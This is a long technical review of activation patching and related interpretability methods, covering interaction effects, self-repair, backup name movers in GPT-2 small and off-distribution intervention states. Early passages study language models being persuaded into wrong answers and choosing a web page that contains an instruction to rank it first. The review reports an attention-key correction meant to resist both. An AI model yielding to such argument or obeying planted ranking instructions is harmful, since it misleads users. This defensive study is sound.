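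This does not explain how the argument changes the attention. Sun and colleagues compared each persuasive prompt with a version that did not name the wrong answer. For example, they changed "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" to "A person was a skilled navigator", but kept Columbus in the list of options. They used only versions that the model answered correctly. They then patched the attention output of certain earlier layers, at the positions of the answer options, from one version into the other, and this changed the final answer.

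They then tested whether this change passed through the attention of the important heads, in two ways:

- **Replaying:** they recorded the attention weights that these heads had after the earlier layer was patched, and inserted only those weights into a run without the patch.
- **Freezing:** they patched the earlier layer again, but held the attention weights of these heads at the values they had without the patch.

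In the small model, replaying means giving A its value for P = 1 while P stays at 0. Y falls from 1.2 to 0.4, so 0.8 of the total drop of 1.8 passes through attention. Freezing means changing P to 1 while A stays at 0.6. Y falls from 1.2 to 0.2, so the other 1.0 bypasses attention. If Owl's assumption held here, replaying would reproduce the full drop and freezing would leave no drop.

In the language models, replaying reproduced much of the earlier patch's effect, and freezing suppressed much of it. From layer-by-layer plots of these results, Sun and colleagues conclude that the attention of the important heads carries a substantial portion of the effect. Including a few other heads from nearby layers generally increased that portion. The effect that remains after freezing may still pass through attention, because Sun and colleagues froze at most five heads in any model and the others could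 still respond.

They also patched eight earlier heads together. Copying these heads' outputs from the persuasive prompt into the version without the name produced 12% to 72% of the difference in the probability of the correct answer, depending on the model. Copying in the other direction produced 26% to 63%. So even where the last step depends mainly on one or two heads, the argument can influence them by many routes.

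To make the models harder to persuade, Sun and colleagues trained a small correction to the key vectors of the heads they had identified as important, which changes how much attention each option gets. On questions held back from training, the correction raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 percentage points and preserved at least 95% of the correct answers that the models gave without persuasion. It is a soft intervention, because the new attention still depends on the prompt. It reduces the bias because Sun and colleagues trained it to favour correct answers over the ones the user argued for. Reversing its sign lowered accuracy by 31 to 42 points.

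The correction worked less well when the models chose among four web pages, one of which contained an instruction to rank it first. It reduced how often they chose that page by 29 to 47 percentage points, but it also changed 18% to 32% of their choices when no page contained such an instruction.

These results are good evidence that attention can carry most of a bias in multiple-choice questions, which suit this mechanism because the model can answer by copying one of the options. When a model writes a caption, the word "frisbee" may not appear anywhere in the input, in which case an attention head can't copy it from there.

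### Confounding by topic

Each of these patches compares two runs on the same prompt. Confounding can return when researchers compare activations across different prompts. Suppose a feed-forward block has no effect on whether a reply is toxic, but is active on 90% of political prompts and only 10% of others. Suppose also that 10% of replies to political prompts and 4% of replies to other prompts are toxic, whether or not the block is active. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, 9.4% of replies are toxic when the block is active and 4.6% when it is not. The difference would be zero if researchers compared only prompts on the same topic, or if they switched the block on and off for any single prompt.

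In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in two language models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini. The models completed prompts from a collection designed to provoke toxic text, and GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's replies and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. Fotouhi and colleagues sorted the prompts into three groups by topic. The share of toxic replies ranged across the groups from 6.6% to 8.7% for Bloomz and from 4.8% to 5.9% for Phi-3-mini.

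They then estimated how much of the prompt's effect on toxicity passed through each feed-forward block. They recorded activations during ordinary runs, without changing them, and weighted the prompts to remove the association between topic and the prompts' other features. This adjustment reduced the differences between the blocks' estimated effects, especially in Bloomz, which suggests that more of the blocks contribute to toxic replies than the unadjusted estimates indicated.

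This is a reason to check for the influence of topic before concluding that a few components cause a behaviour, but the experiment is preliminary. The three groups differ little in toxicity, and Fotouhi and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether disabling the blocks they identify reduces toxic replies. Both sets of estimates also come from the same statistical method, so comparing them does not show that activation patching would have given the unadjusted result.

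Fotouhi and colleagues nevertheless argue that activation patching has the same problem. Their causal graph has an arrow from the topic to the toxicity of the reply that bypasses the prompt. But a model receives only the prompt, so the topic can affect its reply only through the prompt. The topic could affect GPT-4's label, if GPT-4 judges political replies more harshly. It can also distort estimates that, like theirs, use a simplified description of the prompt, because the description may leave out part of the topic. Neither problem changes what a patch does to the model's output on a given prompt.

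Topic can still affect what researchers conclude from patching. If the clean prompts are mostly about politics and the corrupted ones are not, a patch transfers political content along with whatever makes a reply toxic. The mix of topics also changes the average effect. Suppose switching on a block raises the probability of a toxic reply by 10 percentage points on political prompts and by 2 points on others. The average effect is 8.4 points if 80% of the prompts are political and 3.6 points if 20% are. Each average is correct for its own set of prompts, but researchers could rank the model's components differently depending on which set they use.

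## How much of a measured effect belongs to the component itself?

Even on a single pair of prompts, the effect of a patch depends on what the rest of the model is computing. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that noising and denoising can therefore score the same attention head very differently. One head in GPT-2 small scores 2.58 under denoising, which tests whether the head can restore an answer, but only 0.29 under noising, which tests whether the model loses the answer without it.

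### Four runs and three effects

Write Y(b, m) for the output, such as a logit difference. The first number is 1 if the model runs on the clean input and 0 if it runs on the corrupted one. The second is 1 if the component has its clean value and 0 if it has its corrupted value. Four runs cover all the combinations, and they define three effects:

NIE = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

PIE = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

INT = NIE − PIE

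Noising corrupts only the component in a clean run, and the resulting drop in output is the natural indirect effect (NIE). Denoising restores only the component in a corrupted run, and the resulting rise in output is the pure indirect effect (PIE). The interaction effect (INT) is the difference between the NIE and the PIE.

The earlier machine that multiplied S1 by the third number has this kind of interaction. It outputs 54 on the clean input [4, 5, 6] and 20 on the corrupted input [1, 3, 5]. Putting the corrupted S1 into the clean run gives 24, and putting the clean S1 into the corrupted run gives 45. The NIE of S1 is therefore 54 − 24 = 30, the PIE is 45 − 20 = 25, and the INT is the remainder of 5 found earlier.

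The names vary between papers. Judea Pearl proposed the NIE in 2001 and used that name for what Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the PIE. They follow a later convention because noising is now the more common test.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe the PIE as the effect that flows exclusively through the component, because the bypass keeps its corrupted value in both runs. But the two runs that give the NIE also hold the bypass fixed, at its clean value. Swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" turns the old NIE into the new PIE with its sign reversed, and leaves the INT unchanged. Each effect is measured with the rest of the model in a particular state, so neither is the component's effect in isolation.

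### When the output needs both parts, or only one

Two extreme cases show how much the measures can differ. In the first, the output is 1 only if the component and the bypass both have their clean values. In the second, the output is 1 if at least one of them does.

| | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, Y(1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Component corrupted, Y(1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Component restored, Y(0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
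| Corrupted run, Y(0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| NIE | 1 | 0 |
| PIE | 0 | 1 |
| INT | 1 | −1 |

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when more than one cause is enough to produce it, as in the examples of the "Nobel Peace" circuit and the two heads that could each supply "Mary". Overdetermination also complicates input tests, as with the prompt that mentioned Tuesday twice.

Patching and ablation can also disagree when effects add up. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that patching any one of several components can reverse a model's decision even though ablating any one of them does not. Suppose a model answers "no" when its score is negative, and two components contribute −0.5 each. Removing one leaves a score of −0.5, so the answer is still "no". Replacing it with a value of +1 from another input makes a larger change, which raises the score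 to 0.5 and switches the answer to "yes".

### Why every component has a bypass

Patching an attention head changes what that head adds to the residual stream, but not what the stream already contains or what the other heads in the same layer add. These unchanged parts are the head's bypass. Later layers receive the sum of the head's output and its bypass, and the two interact if those layers respond nonlinearly to the sum.

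Suppose the later layers square their input, so Y = (m + b)², where m comes from the component and b from the bypass. If m and b are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, the four combinations of clean and corrupted values give outputs of 4, 1, 1 and 0, and the INT is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. If the clean values are only 0.5, the outputs are 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and the INT falls to 0.5. If the later layers multiplied by 3 instead of squaring, the INT would be zero however far apart the clean and corrupted values were.

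Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the general version,

|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ · ‖δB‖ · C,

where δM and δB are the changes in the component and the bypass between the two inputs, the bars denote length, and C is the greatest curvature of the output measure over the region between the four runs. INT must therefore be small if the two inputs produce similar activations, or if the later layers are almost linear in that region.

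To see how much this matters in practice, they ranked every attention head by its average NIE and by its average PIE, and calculated the rank correlation. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. These are the results for GPT-2 small:

| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | Singular becomes plural, or the reverse | 0.996 |
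| Completing a name | The two names swap places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A gendered word changes | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | The starting year now ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| Completing a name | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |

The correlation was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for completing a name in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for choosing a later year in GPT-2 XL.

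The two name-completion results are the best evidence that the choice of corrupted input matters, because both use the same model and task. In the year task, the corrupted prompt changes only two digits, but the two rankings differ about as much as they do with three new names, so similar wording doesn't guarantee that the rankings will agree. The bound depends on distances between activations, which a researcher can't judge by comparing the texts.

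Researchers often benchmark circuit-finding methods on Tracr models, small transformers that a compiler builds from a known program. INT was effectively zero for every pair of component and input in 99 of 129 such models, because the compiler stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream. A method can therefore do well on these models without handling interactions.

### How GPT-2 small completes a name

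The most useful test case is the name-completion circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild*, because researchers worked out the roles of its heads partly by disabling whole groups of them. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. This one has 26 attention heads. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it works roughly as follows:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. The induction heads rely on previous-token heads, which copy information about each word to the position after it.
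2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the repeated subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the attention that the next group pays to "John".
3. Name movers attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it into the answer.

Two negative name movers do the opposite of the last step and lower the score for "Mary".

When the researchers disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads were now supplying the name. The researchers called the eight heads with the most influence after the knockout "backup name movers".

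Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the NIE and PIE of each head on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt of each pair. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and the numbers in brackets are ranks among all 144 heads.

| Head | Role | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
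| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |

L9H9 can restore much of the answer by itself, but corrupting it does little harm. L9H6 has the second-highest PIE, but corrupting it in a clean run improves the answer, so a ranking by NIE would place it among the three most harmful heads. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE, but between 15th and 128th by NIE.

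Ranking heads by PIE rather than NIE misses most of the heads that support the name movers. The top 26 heads by NIE include all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, while the top 26 by PIE include only one of them, L5H5. The corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so restoring a head that helps the name movers choose between those names can't make them copy "Mary".

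### What happens after an ablation

The backup heads are one example of self-repair, in which later parts of a model make up for some of the damage from an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts. After they ablated a middle attention layer, later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so self-repair doesn't require dropout. *Interpretability in the Wild* had suggested that dropout was the source of backup heads.

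McGrath and colleagues found that the later layers compensated for the ablation in two ways. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more to the answer. In other cases, feed-forward blocks that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less, because the ablation had already reduced it.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right word, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was common in the later layers of several models, but it varied greatly from one word to the next and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

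Some of this repair needs no backup component at all. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure S of the stream's size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If S′ is the size after the ablation, the change in the right word's logit from this step is

(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in the head's contribution).

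Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's 0.5 contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30% of self-repair. Setting a head's output to zero can change the scale more than replacing it with the head's output on another text, so the type of ablation also affects how important the head appears.

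Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it has one. In their view, later units respond to a signal in fixed proportion, whether or not anything has been ablated. For example, if a head adds 1.0 to a score and a later unit always cancels 40% of that, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.6. The later unit seems to repair the damage because it no longer has that signal to cancel. In four language models, 68 of the 81 directions they tested followed such a rule. The tests used one task, so they don't show that the same rule explains the irregular results on ordinary text.

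This account fits the feed-forward blocks that McGrath and colleagues described. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in the language model Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten attention heads one by one, backup heads contributed more and the heads that suppress copying contributed less.

### Finding backups by testing heads together

Testing one head at a time may miss a backup head. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that a completely dormant backup in the intact model can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head by its activation, gradient or ablation effect. To find backups, they measure each head's ablation effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, then rank heads by how much the effect grows.

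Gong and colleagues tested the growth score on GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, where it ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Part of this success is expected, because *Interpretability in the Wild* had also selected the backups by their influence after the name movers were removed. In a more independent test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the heads their method had found at their original outputs, so that these heads couldn't respond. The model's preference for the right name then fell sharply.

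The method requires a researcher to know which main heads to remove. It also finds components that matter only after those heads are removed, and it is debatable whether these belong in an explanation of the intact model. They do if the explanation has to predict what happens when someone edits or disables part of the model, but they are irrelevant to how the model answered one ordinary prompt.

Testing components together reveals how they interact with each other as well as with the bypass. In the year task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating one feed-forward block lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops, so each block partly compensates for the loss of the other.

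The opposite happened when they ablated whole groups of heads in the name task. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. This is because ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit is gone, when those heads push the model towards the wrong name.

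The loss of 1.44 is also much larger than the 0.46 that *Interpretability in the Wild* reported for the heads outside the circuit. That paper used average activations instead of activations from a single corrupted prompt, and different token positions. The same circuit can therefore look more or less complete depending on how researchers disable everything outside it.

### Is interaction a problem or a finding?

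Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report INT instead of trying to remove it. They draw an analogy to a medical study in which drinking alcohol appeared to raise the risk of a stomach infection in younger people and lower it in older people. A single average would hide this difference, which is the most useful result. In GPT-2 small, INT is negative for the name movers and positive for the heads that support them. Ranking heads by NIE or PIE alone does not show this.

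This is a good reason to run both noising and denoising, especially since the clean and corrupted runs are the same for every component. But the sign of INT doesn't identify a head's role, because it is positive both for the supporting heads and for the negative name movers, which harm the answer. A negative INT also doesn't show which component a head can replace. Three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers had negative INT, but their effects barely changed when Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers. The effect of L10H2, a backup head with an INT close to zero, did change, rising from 0.05 to 0.31. Researchers could interpret the signs in this circuit because they already knew what most of the heads did.

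Interactions can also be small. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, asked whether a head's measured effect stays the same after an earlier head changes. Patching one head at a time generally can't answer this. Suppose B normally equals 2A, and both are 0 in the clean run. Compare two possible rules for the output:

Y = A + B

Y = A + B + A·(B − 2A)

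The extra term is zero if a researcher changes A, because B follows it, and if the researcher changes only B, because A stays at 0. The two rules give different results only if the researcher sets both. With A at 1 and B at 0, the first rule gives 1 and the second gives −1.

Kadu and colleagues therefore set the outputs of an S-inhibition head and a name mover separately. Changing the S-inhibition head typically altered the name mover's effect by only 2.6%, although individual combinations could differ by much more. The interaction was similarly small on 24 new prompts. This is compatible with the large INT values above. S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing what the name movers attend to, and fixing the name mover's output blocks that route, so the remaining effects were close to additive.

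### The second input changes which heads matter

An input test that changes the names in a prompt measures the total effect, Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0). This effect depends on the two prompts, but measuring it doesn't require deciding what the rest of the model should be doing. An internal test has to divide the total effect among components, and the division depends on both the prompts and the direction of patching.

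A head's measured effect can depend heavily on the corrupted prompt. When that prompt contains three unrelated names, the induction head L5H5 has the second-highest NIE of all 144 heads. When it instead swaps "Mary" and "John", neither L5H5 nor the other three induction heads are in the top 26, even though the model and the clean prompt are the same.

The likely reason is that these induction heads mostly carry the position of the repeated name. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports little effect from replacing their output, together with the duplicate-token heads' output, with output from a sentence that repeats a different name in the same place. Swapping the two names doesn't move the repetition, so the patch gives an induction head almost the value it already had. A claim that L5H5 "matters for completing names" is therefore incomplete unless it includes which change in the prompt the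 head responds to.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

Even with a fixed pair of prompt types and a fixed kind of patch, a result from a few hundred prompts could be due to chance. Researchers also tend to check results as they arrive and stop when the results look convincing, which makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. In Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, a researcher first states which inputs and interventions a claim covers and chooses a score that ranges from 0 to 1. The method then gives a confidence interval for the average score that remains valid however often the researcher checks the results.

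With 2,000 tests and 95% confidence, the simplest bound that allows repeated checking gives a margin of 0.070, compared with about 0.030 for a standard bound that requires choosing the sample size in advance. Asiaee's preferred version narrows the interval when scores vary little, and its margin in the name task was about 0.005.

Asiaee copied the clean activations of a set of heads into a corrupted run and used the method to test how much of the clean answer they restored. A 13-head circuit restored 97.2% on average, and 102 tests were enough to certify that the true average was at least 90%. The three name movers alone restored 96.4%, and it took 110 tests to certify the same 90% minimum.

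The rest of the circuit may still be necessary despite that second result, because the clean outputs of the name movers already reflect the work of earlier heads, as with the neuron that completed "Nobel Peace". The score also counts any recovery below zero as 0% and any above 100% as 100%. If a patch restored 50% of the answer on half of the prompts and −50% on the other half, the true average would be zero, but the certified average would be 25%.

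The claim a test supports depends on the interventions it uses. Asiaee compressed a network that recognises handwritten digits and swapped hidden units between pairs of images to test whether the compressed version still behaved like the original. The two networks agreed 98.4% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 55.9% when the chance was 50%. Both figures are sound estimates, but the method can't determine which test is right for a given explanation.

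Asiaee distinguishes estimating a causal quantity from identifying the right one, and says the method does only the first. For L9H9, Vaidvanathan and colleagues' 1,000 prompt pairs give 95% margins of 0.07 for the PIE and 0.04 for the NIE. More prompts would narrow both margins, but the two values would still be about 2.3 apart.

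## Do interventions create states the model would never reach?

An internal intervention can create a combination of activations that no single input would produce. The output may then change because the combination is unlike anything that occurred in training, rather than because of what the patched component normally does. Input perturbations can mislead in a similar way, since the training data may not have included a photograph with a grey square over a dog's ear. The risk with both methods depends on how far they take the model from its ordinary states.

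### Grey squares, missing words and noise

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.90 for "dog". Covering the ear with a grey square lowers this to 0.60, and covering an equally large patch of lawn lowers it to 0.65. Most of the drop then probably comes from the square itself rather than from hiding the ear. Deleting a word can likewise leave a sentence that nobody would write, and adding noise to a word's embedding gives the model a vector that matches no word.

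Hooker and colleagues raised this objection to feature-removal tests in a 2019 paper and proposed retraining as a remedy. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes their test, ROAR (remove and retrain). Researchers mask the features that an explanation ranks highest, train a new network on the masked data, and compare its accuracy with that of a network trained on randomly masked data. Because the new network has seen grey squares during training, a large extra loss of accuracy suggests that the explanation picked out useful features. A companion test, KAR (keep and retrain), keeps only the highest-ranked features and checks whether a network can still learn from them.

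Retraining takes a lot of compute. Comparing four explanation methods at five levels of masking requires training 20 new networks, plus five for random masking, so researchers have used these tests only at small scale.

Retraining also replaces the model that the researcher wanted to explain. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the model uses only x1, but x2 always equals x1. If researchers remove x1 and retrain, the new model can use x2 instead and lose no accuracy. x1 would then be rated unimportant under ROAR, although the original model used nothing else. The test measures whether a feature carries information that the rest of the data lacks, not whether a particular model relies on it.

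More natural replacements make it possible to test the original model. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda advised swapping words instead of adding noise, and in 2025, V-SEAM used repainted photographs. But *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) objects that researchers lose precise control over an edit when a generative model makes it. For example, a generator filling the hole left by a dog's ear may draw another ear. The classifier's answer then stays the same even if the classifier depends on ears. People can at least look at the edited picture and reject it, as Wang and colleagues did.

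### Mixing two ordinary activations

Nobody can check an activation by looking at it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that even a patch between two ordinary activations can produce an unusual one. Suppose a network represents each picture of a dog by two numbers, and the resulting points fill a disc of radius r. One picture lies at the right edge, at (r, 0) from the centre, and another at the top, at (0, r). A patch that takes the first number from one and the second number from the other gives (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

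√(r² + r²) = r√2,

or about 1.41r, so the patched state is outside the disc.

Grant and colleagues also prove, more generally, that boxes with sides parallel to the axes are the only convex regions where every such swap stays inside the region. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

The proof does not show that most swaps create states the model would never reach. If both points are drawn uniformly from the disc, only about 9% of swaps land outside it. The share is much higher when the two numbers are correlated. If they are always equal, every swap between two different values makes them unequal. SHAP has the same problem when it gives a model x1 = 0 with x2 = 1 and the two inputs are always equal in the data.

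To see how common this is in practice, Grant and colleagues tested three methods on language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One adds the difference between two groups' average activations, one replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and one patches directions found by a version of distributed alignment search. They compared the resulting activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that points in one set must move to match the other set. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They also used other measures, such as the distance to the nearest natural activation.

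### When does an unusual state matter?

An unusual activation does no harm if what is unusual about it doesn't affect later layers. Suppose the next layer depends only on the sum of two neurons' activations. Adding 1 to one and subtracting 1 from the other may give a pair of values that no input produces, but the sum stays the same. The change v is then in the null space of the next layer's weight matrix W, so Wv = 0 and W(h + v) = Wh, where h is the original activation vector. Similarly, if later layers depend only on whether a value is positive, changing it from 3 to 1 has no effect.

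Grant and colleagues stress that the harm from putting a model in a state it would never reach depends on the claim being made. A change that cancels out when the neurons' contributions are summed can invalidate a claim about how much each neuron contributes without affecting a claim about the model's output.

They also construct a small network in which an unusual state gives a misleading result. The network receives four numbers, a, b, c and d, and has three hidden units:

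u1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

u3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The model answers A if the sum of its units is positive and B otherwise. Two natural states lead to each answer. A researcher tries to change the answer from B to A by adding the average difference between the A states and the B states, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State (a, b, c, d) | u1 | u2 | u3 | Sum |
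|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shifted B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The experiment appears to succeed because both shifted states give the answer A, but one of them does so only through u3, which is zero in every natural state. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. The other works through u1, which natural A states also use, so a researcher who checked only that case would find nothing wrong.

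The same shift can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a context value and a third answer, C. When the context value is 0.9, the state that activates u3 leads to C, although none of the four natural states would. Researchers can't test every context, so they may miss such an effect.

One remedy is to move the shifted state to the nearest point between the natural A states, which in this example is their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The sum there is 0, so the network outputs B again. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the shift had worked only by leaving the natural range. However, the midpoint is not a natural state either, and the network doesn't classify it as A even though it is the average of two A states. The failure of the corrected patch is therefore weak evidence about how the network normally produces A.

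### Training a search to stay close

Distributed alignment search learns which directions to patch, so researchers can also train it to avoid unusual states. Grant and colleagues add a penalty called the counterfactual latent loss. For each patched activation ĥ, they collect natural activations that have the intended values of the variables and average them to get a target, h_CL. The penalty is

½·‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½·cos(ĥ, h_CL),

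where the bars denote length and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is smallest when they are close together and point the same way.

In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this penalty reduced the distance from natural activations without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, replacing the usual training objective with a modified version of the penalty reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was above 99% with both objectives, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

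Directions that Grant and colleagues trained with the penalty also worked better on classes not used in the search. Across 30 training runs, a larger distance from natural activations was associated with lower accuracy on new classes and explained 73% of the variation in that accuracy. But the runs used three different training objectives, which could affect both distance and accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that the unusual states caused the errors.

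The target is an average, so it may also be a state the model never reaches, like the midpoint in the small network. Grant and colleagues say that the penalty reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out, and that they have no general way to tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

### The dispute over learned directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a learned patch can produce the expected output through a route that the model does not normally use. Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output y:

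h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, and y = 2·h2 + h3.

Only unit h3 carries the signal. Unit h1 is disconnected because it has no effect on the output. Unit h2 is dormant because it is always 0 but would change the output if it took another value.

Patching from a run on 5 into a run on 1 along the diagonal between h1 and h2 adds 2 to each, because the runs differ by 4 in h1 and 0 in h2, and the patch splits this difference equally. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. Patching h3 would give the same output, but no input to the network produces the hidden state (3, 2, 1).

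Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small's name-completion task. They patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the two names, and trained a direction to carry that order. They did this in the residual stream after layer 8 and in that layer's feed-forward block, which earlier work had found to contribute little. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one. A fall of 100% means the model no longer prefers the right name on average.

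| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

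Patching the whole block slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the direction, which has no effect on later layers. The block has 3,072 hidden neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions in it have no effect on its output. A learned direction can combine one of these, which differs between two inputs, with a dormant direction, so that patching activates the dormant one. For a direction learned in the residual stream, removing the disconnected part made little difference, and Makelov and colleagues consider that direction a faithful representation of the order.

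Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" for these effects, which they regard as facts about how a network arranges its representations. They argue that the test for such effects would also reject good explanations. When they apply the test to h3 in the copying network, removing the disconnected part leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

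That figure depends on the length of the remaining vector. Wu and colleagues leave it shorter than 1 and say that rescaling it would make the loss larger. But a patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, which gives an output of 5, so h3 passes the test. The misleading diagonal then passes too, because the output depends on only one direction and rescaling turns both vectors into that direction. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, more than h3 does. The test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in this small network, though not quite for the reason Wu and colleagues give.

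They also object to the measure, because a 50% fall in the logit difference can mean that the probability of the right name went from 0.505 to 0.5025, which changes nothing in practice. In GPT-2 small, however, the average logit difference is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and a fall of 46.7% lowers the odds to about 6 to 1. This is a substantial change, even though the model usually still gives the right name, and several such components together could reverse the answer.

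The two sides largely agree about the feed-forward block itself. Wu and colleagues read the 4.2% in the last column as a failure to find anything, and their own tests suggest that the block holds hardly any information about the order of the names. They also criticise a second experiment, on recalling facts, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, a later version with Geiger as an additional author, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) partly accept this criticism and write that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits to a small dataset.

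### A part that does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how patching a learned direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation that contains it. Suppose that switching the input changes an activation by (1, 0), and that the output rises equally with both coordinates. Patching the whole activation raises the output by 1. Patching only along a direction 22.5 degrees away from the change moves the activation by about (0.854, 0.354) and raises the output by 1.207. The effect is larger because this patch also changes the second coordinate, which switching the input never does.

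If the output depended only on the second coordinate, patching the whole activation would leave the output unchanged, but patching along a direction at 45 degrees would raise it by 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this effect.

To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove this, and also that a search that optimizes for a larger effect will choose such parts when they exist.

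In experiments on fourteen models, alignment search with its usual training objective had a larger effect on almost all tasks than patching the whole activation, when both were applied just before the output. On one set of movie reviews, its effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B was three times that of patching the whole activation. Training the search to match the effect of switching the whole input removed most of the excess. In the middle of the network, the search with the usual objective found effects even where patching the whole activation had no significant effect.

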